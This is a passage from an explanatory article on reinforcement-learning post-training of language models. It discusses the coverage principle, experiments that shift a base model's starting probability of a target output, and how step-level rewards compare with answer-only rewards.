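The same paper also describes a two-round method in which the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. Half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution chosen to cover all feature directions. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because computing the distribution requires the features of the possible responses to every prompt. The method saves labels, but that computation is infeasible for text.

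### What happens when researchers change the coverage?

The coverage principle, a term from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), holds that pre-training makes post-training possible by giving good responses a non-negligible probability. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing that probability directly. They fine-tuned some models to write a 14-word film quote more often and others to avoid it, then trained all of them by reinforcement learning with a reward for writing the exact quote.

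| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Fine-tuned on the quote: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

Every model that had learned to avoid the quote stayed at 0%. These results fit the principle well, and differences between models can't explain them, since the same model can appear in both columns. A longer run or larger batches might have succeeded with the two small unmodified models, despite their low starting probability. At 0.31%, about one response in 320 earns a reward, which the theory counts as frequent enough to learn from.

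Clay and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition problem. They compared a reward for the right answer with one that also gave credit for five intermediate results, as judged by another language model.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
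| Trained away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that has almost no support in the base model. The results for the unmodified model support a weaker claim, because it already solved the problem 3.9% of the time. Where the starting rate was 0%, rewarding individual steps didn't produce any right answers either, although the model earned more partial credit as training went on. Each measurement used only 128 attempts, so the true rate could also be about 2% when the measured rate was 0%.

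Coverage of the final answer doesn't fully explain these results. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% on the quote and reached 99.9% when rewarded only for complete success, while the unmodified model in this test started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%. The models and tasks differ, so other aspects of training must matter too.

Step rewards can also help when coverage is already good. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model that solved 33% of a set of school mathematics problems reached 54% after training with a reward for final answers and 64% with a reward for steps. With a reward that gave the steps a weight of only 10%, it reached 49%, less than with final answers alone. At a starting accuracy of 33%, most batches contain plenty of right answers, so the benefit probably comes from better feedback on which steps were right, rather than from reaching answers the base model could never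 find.
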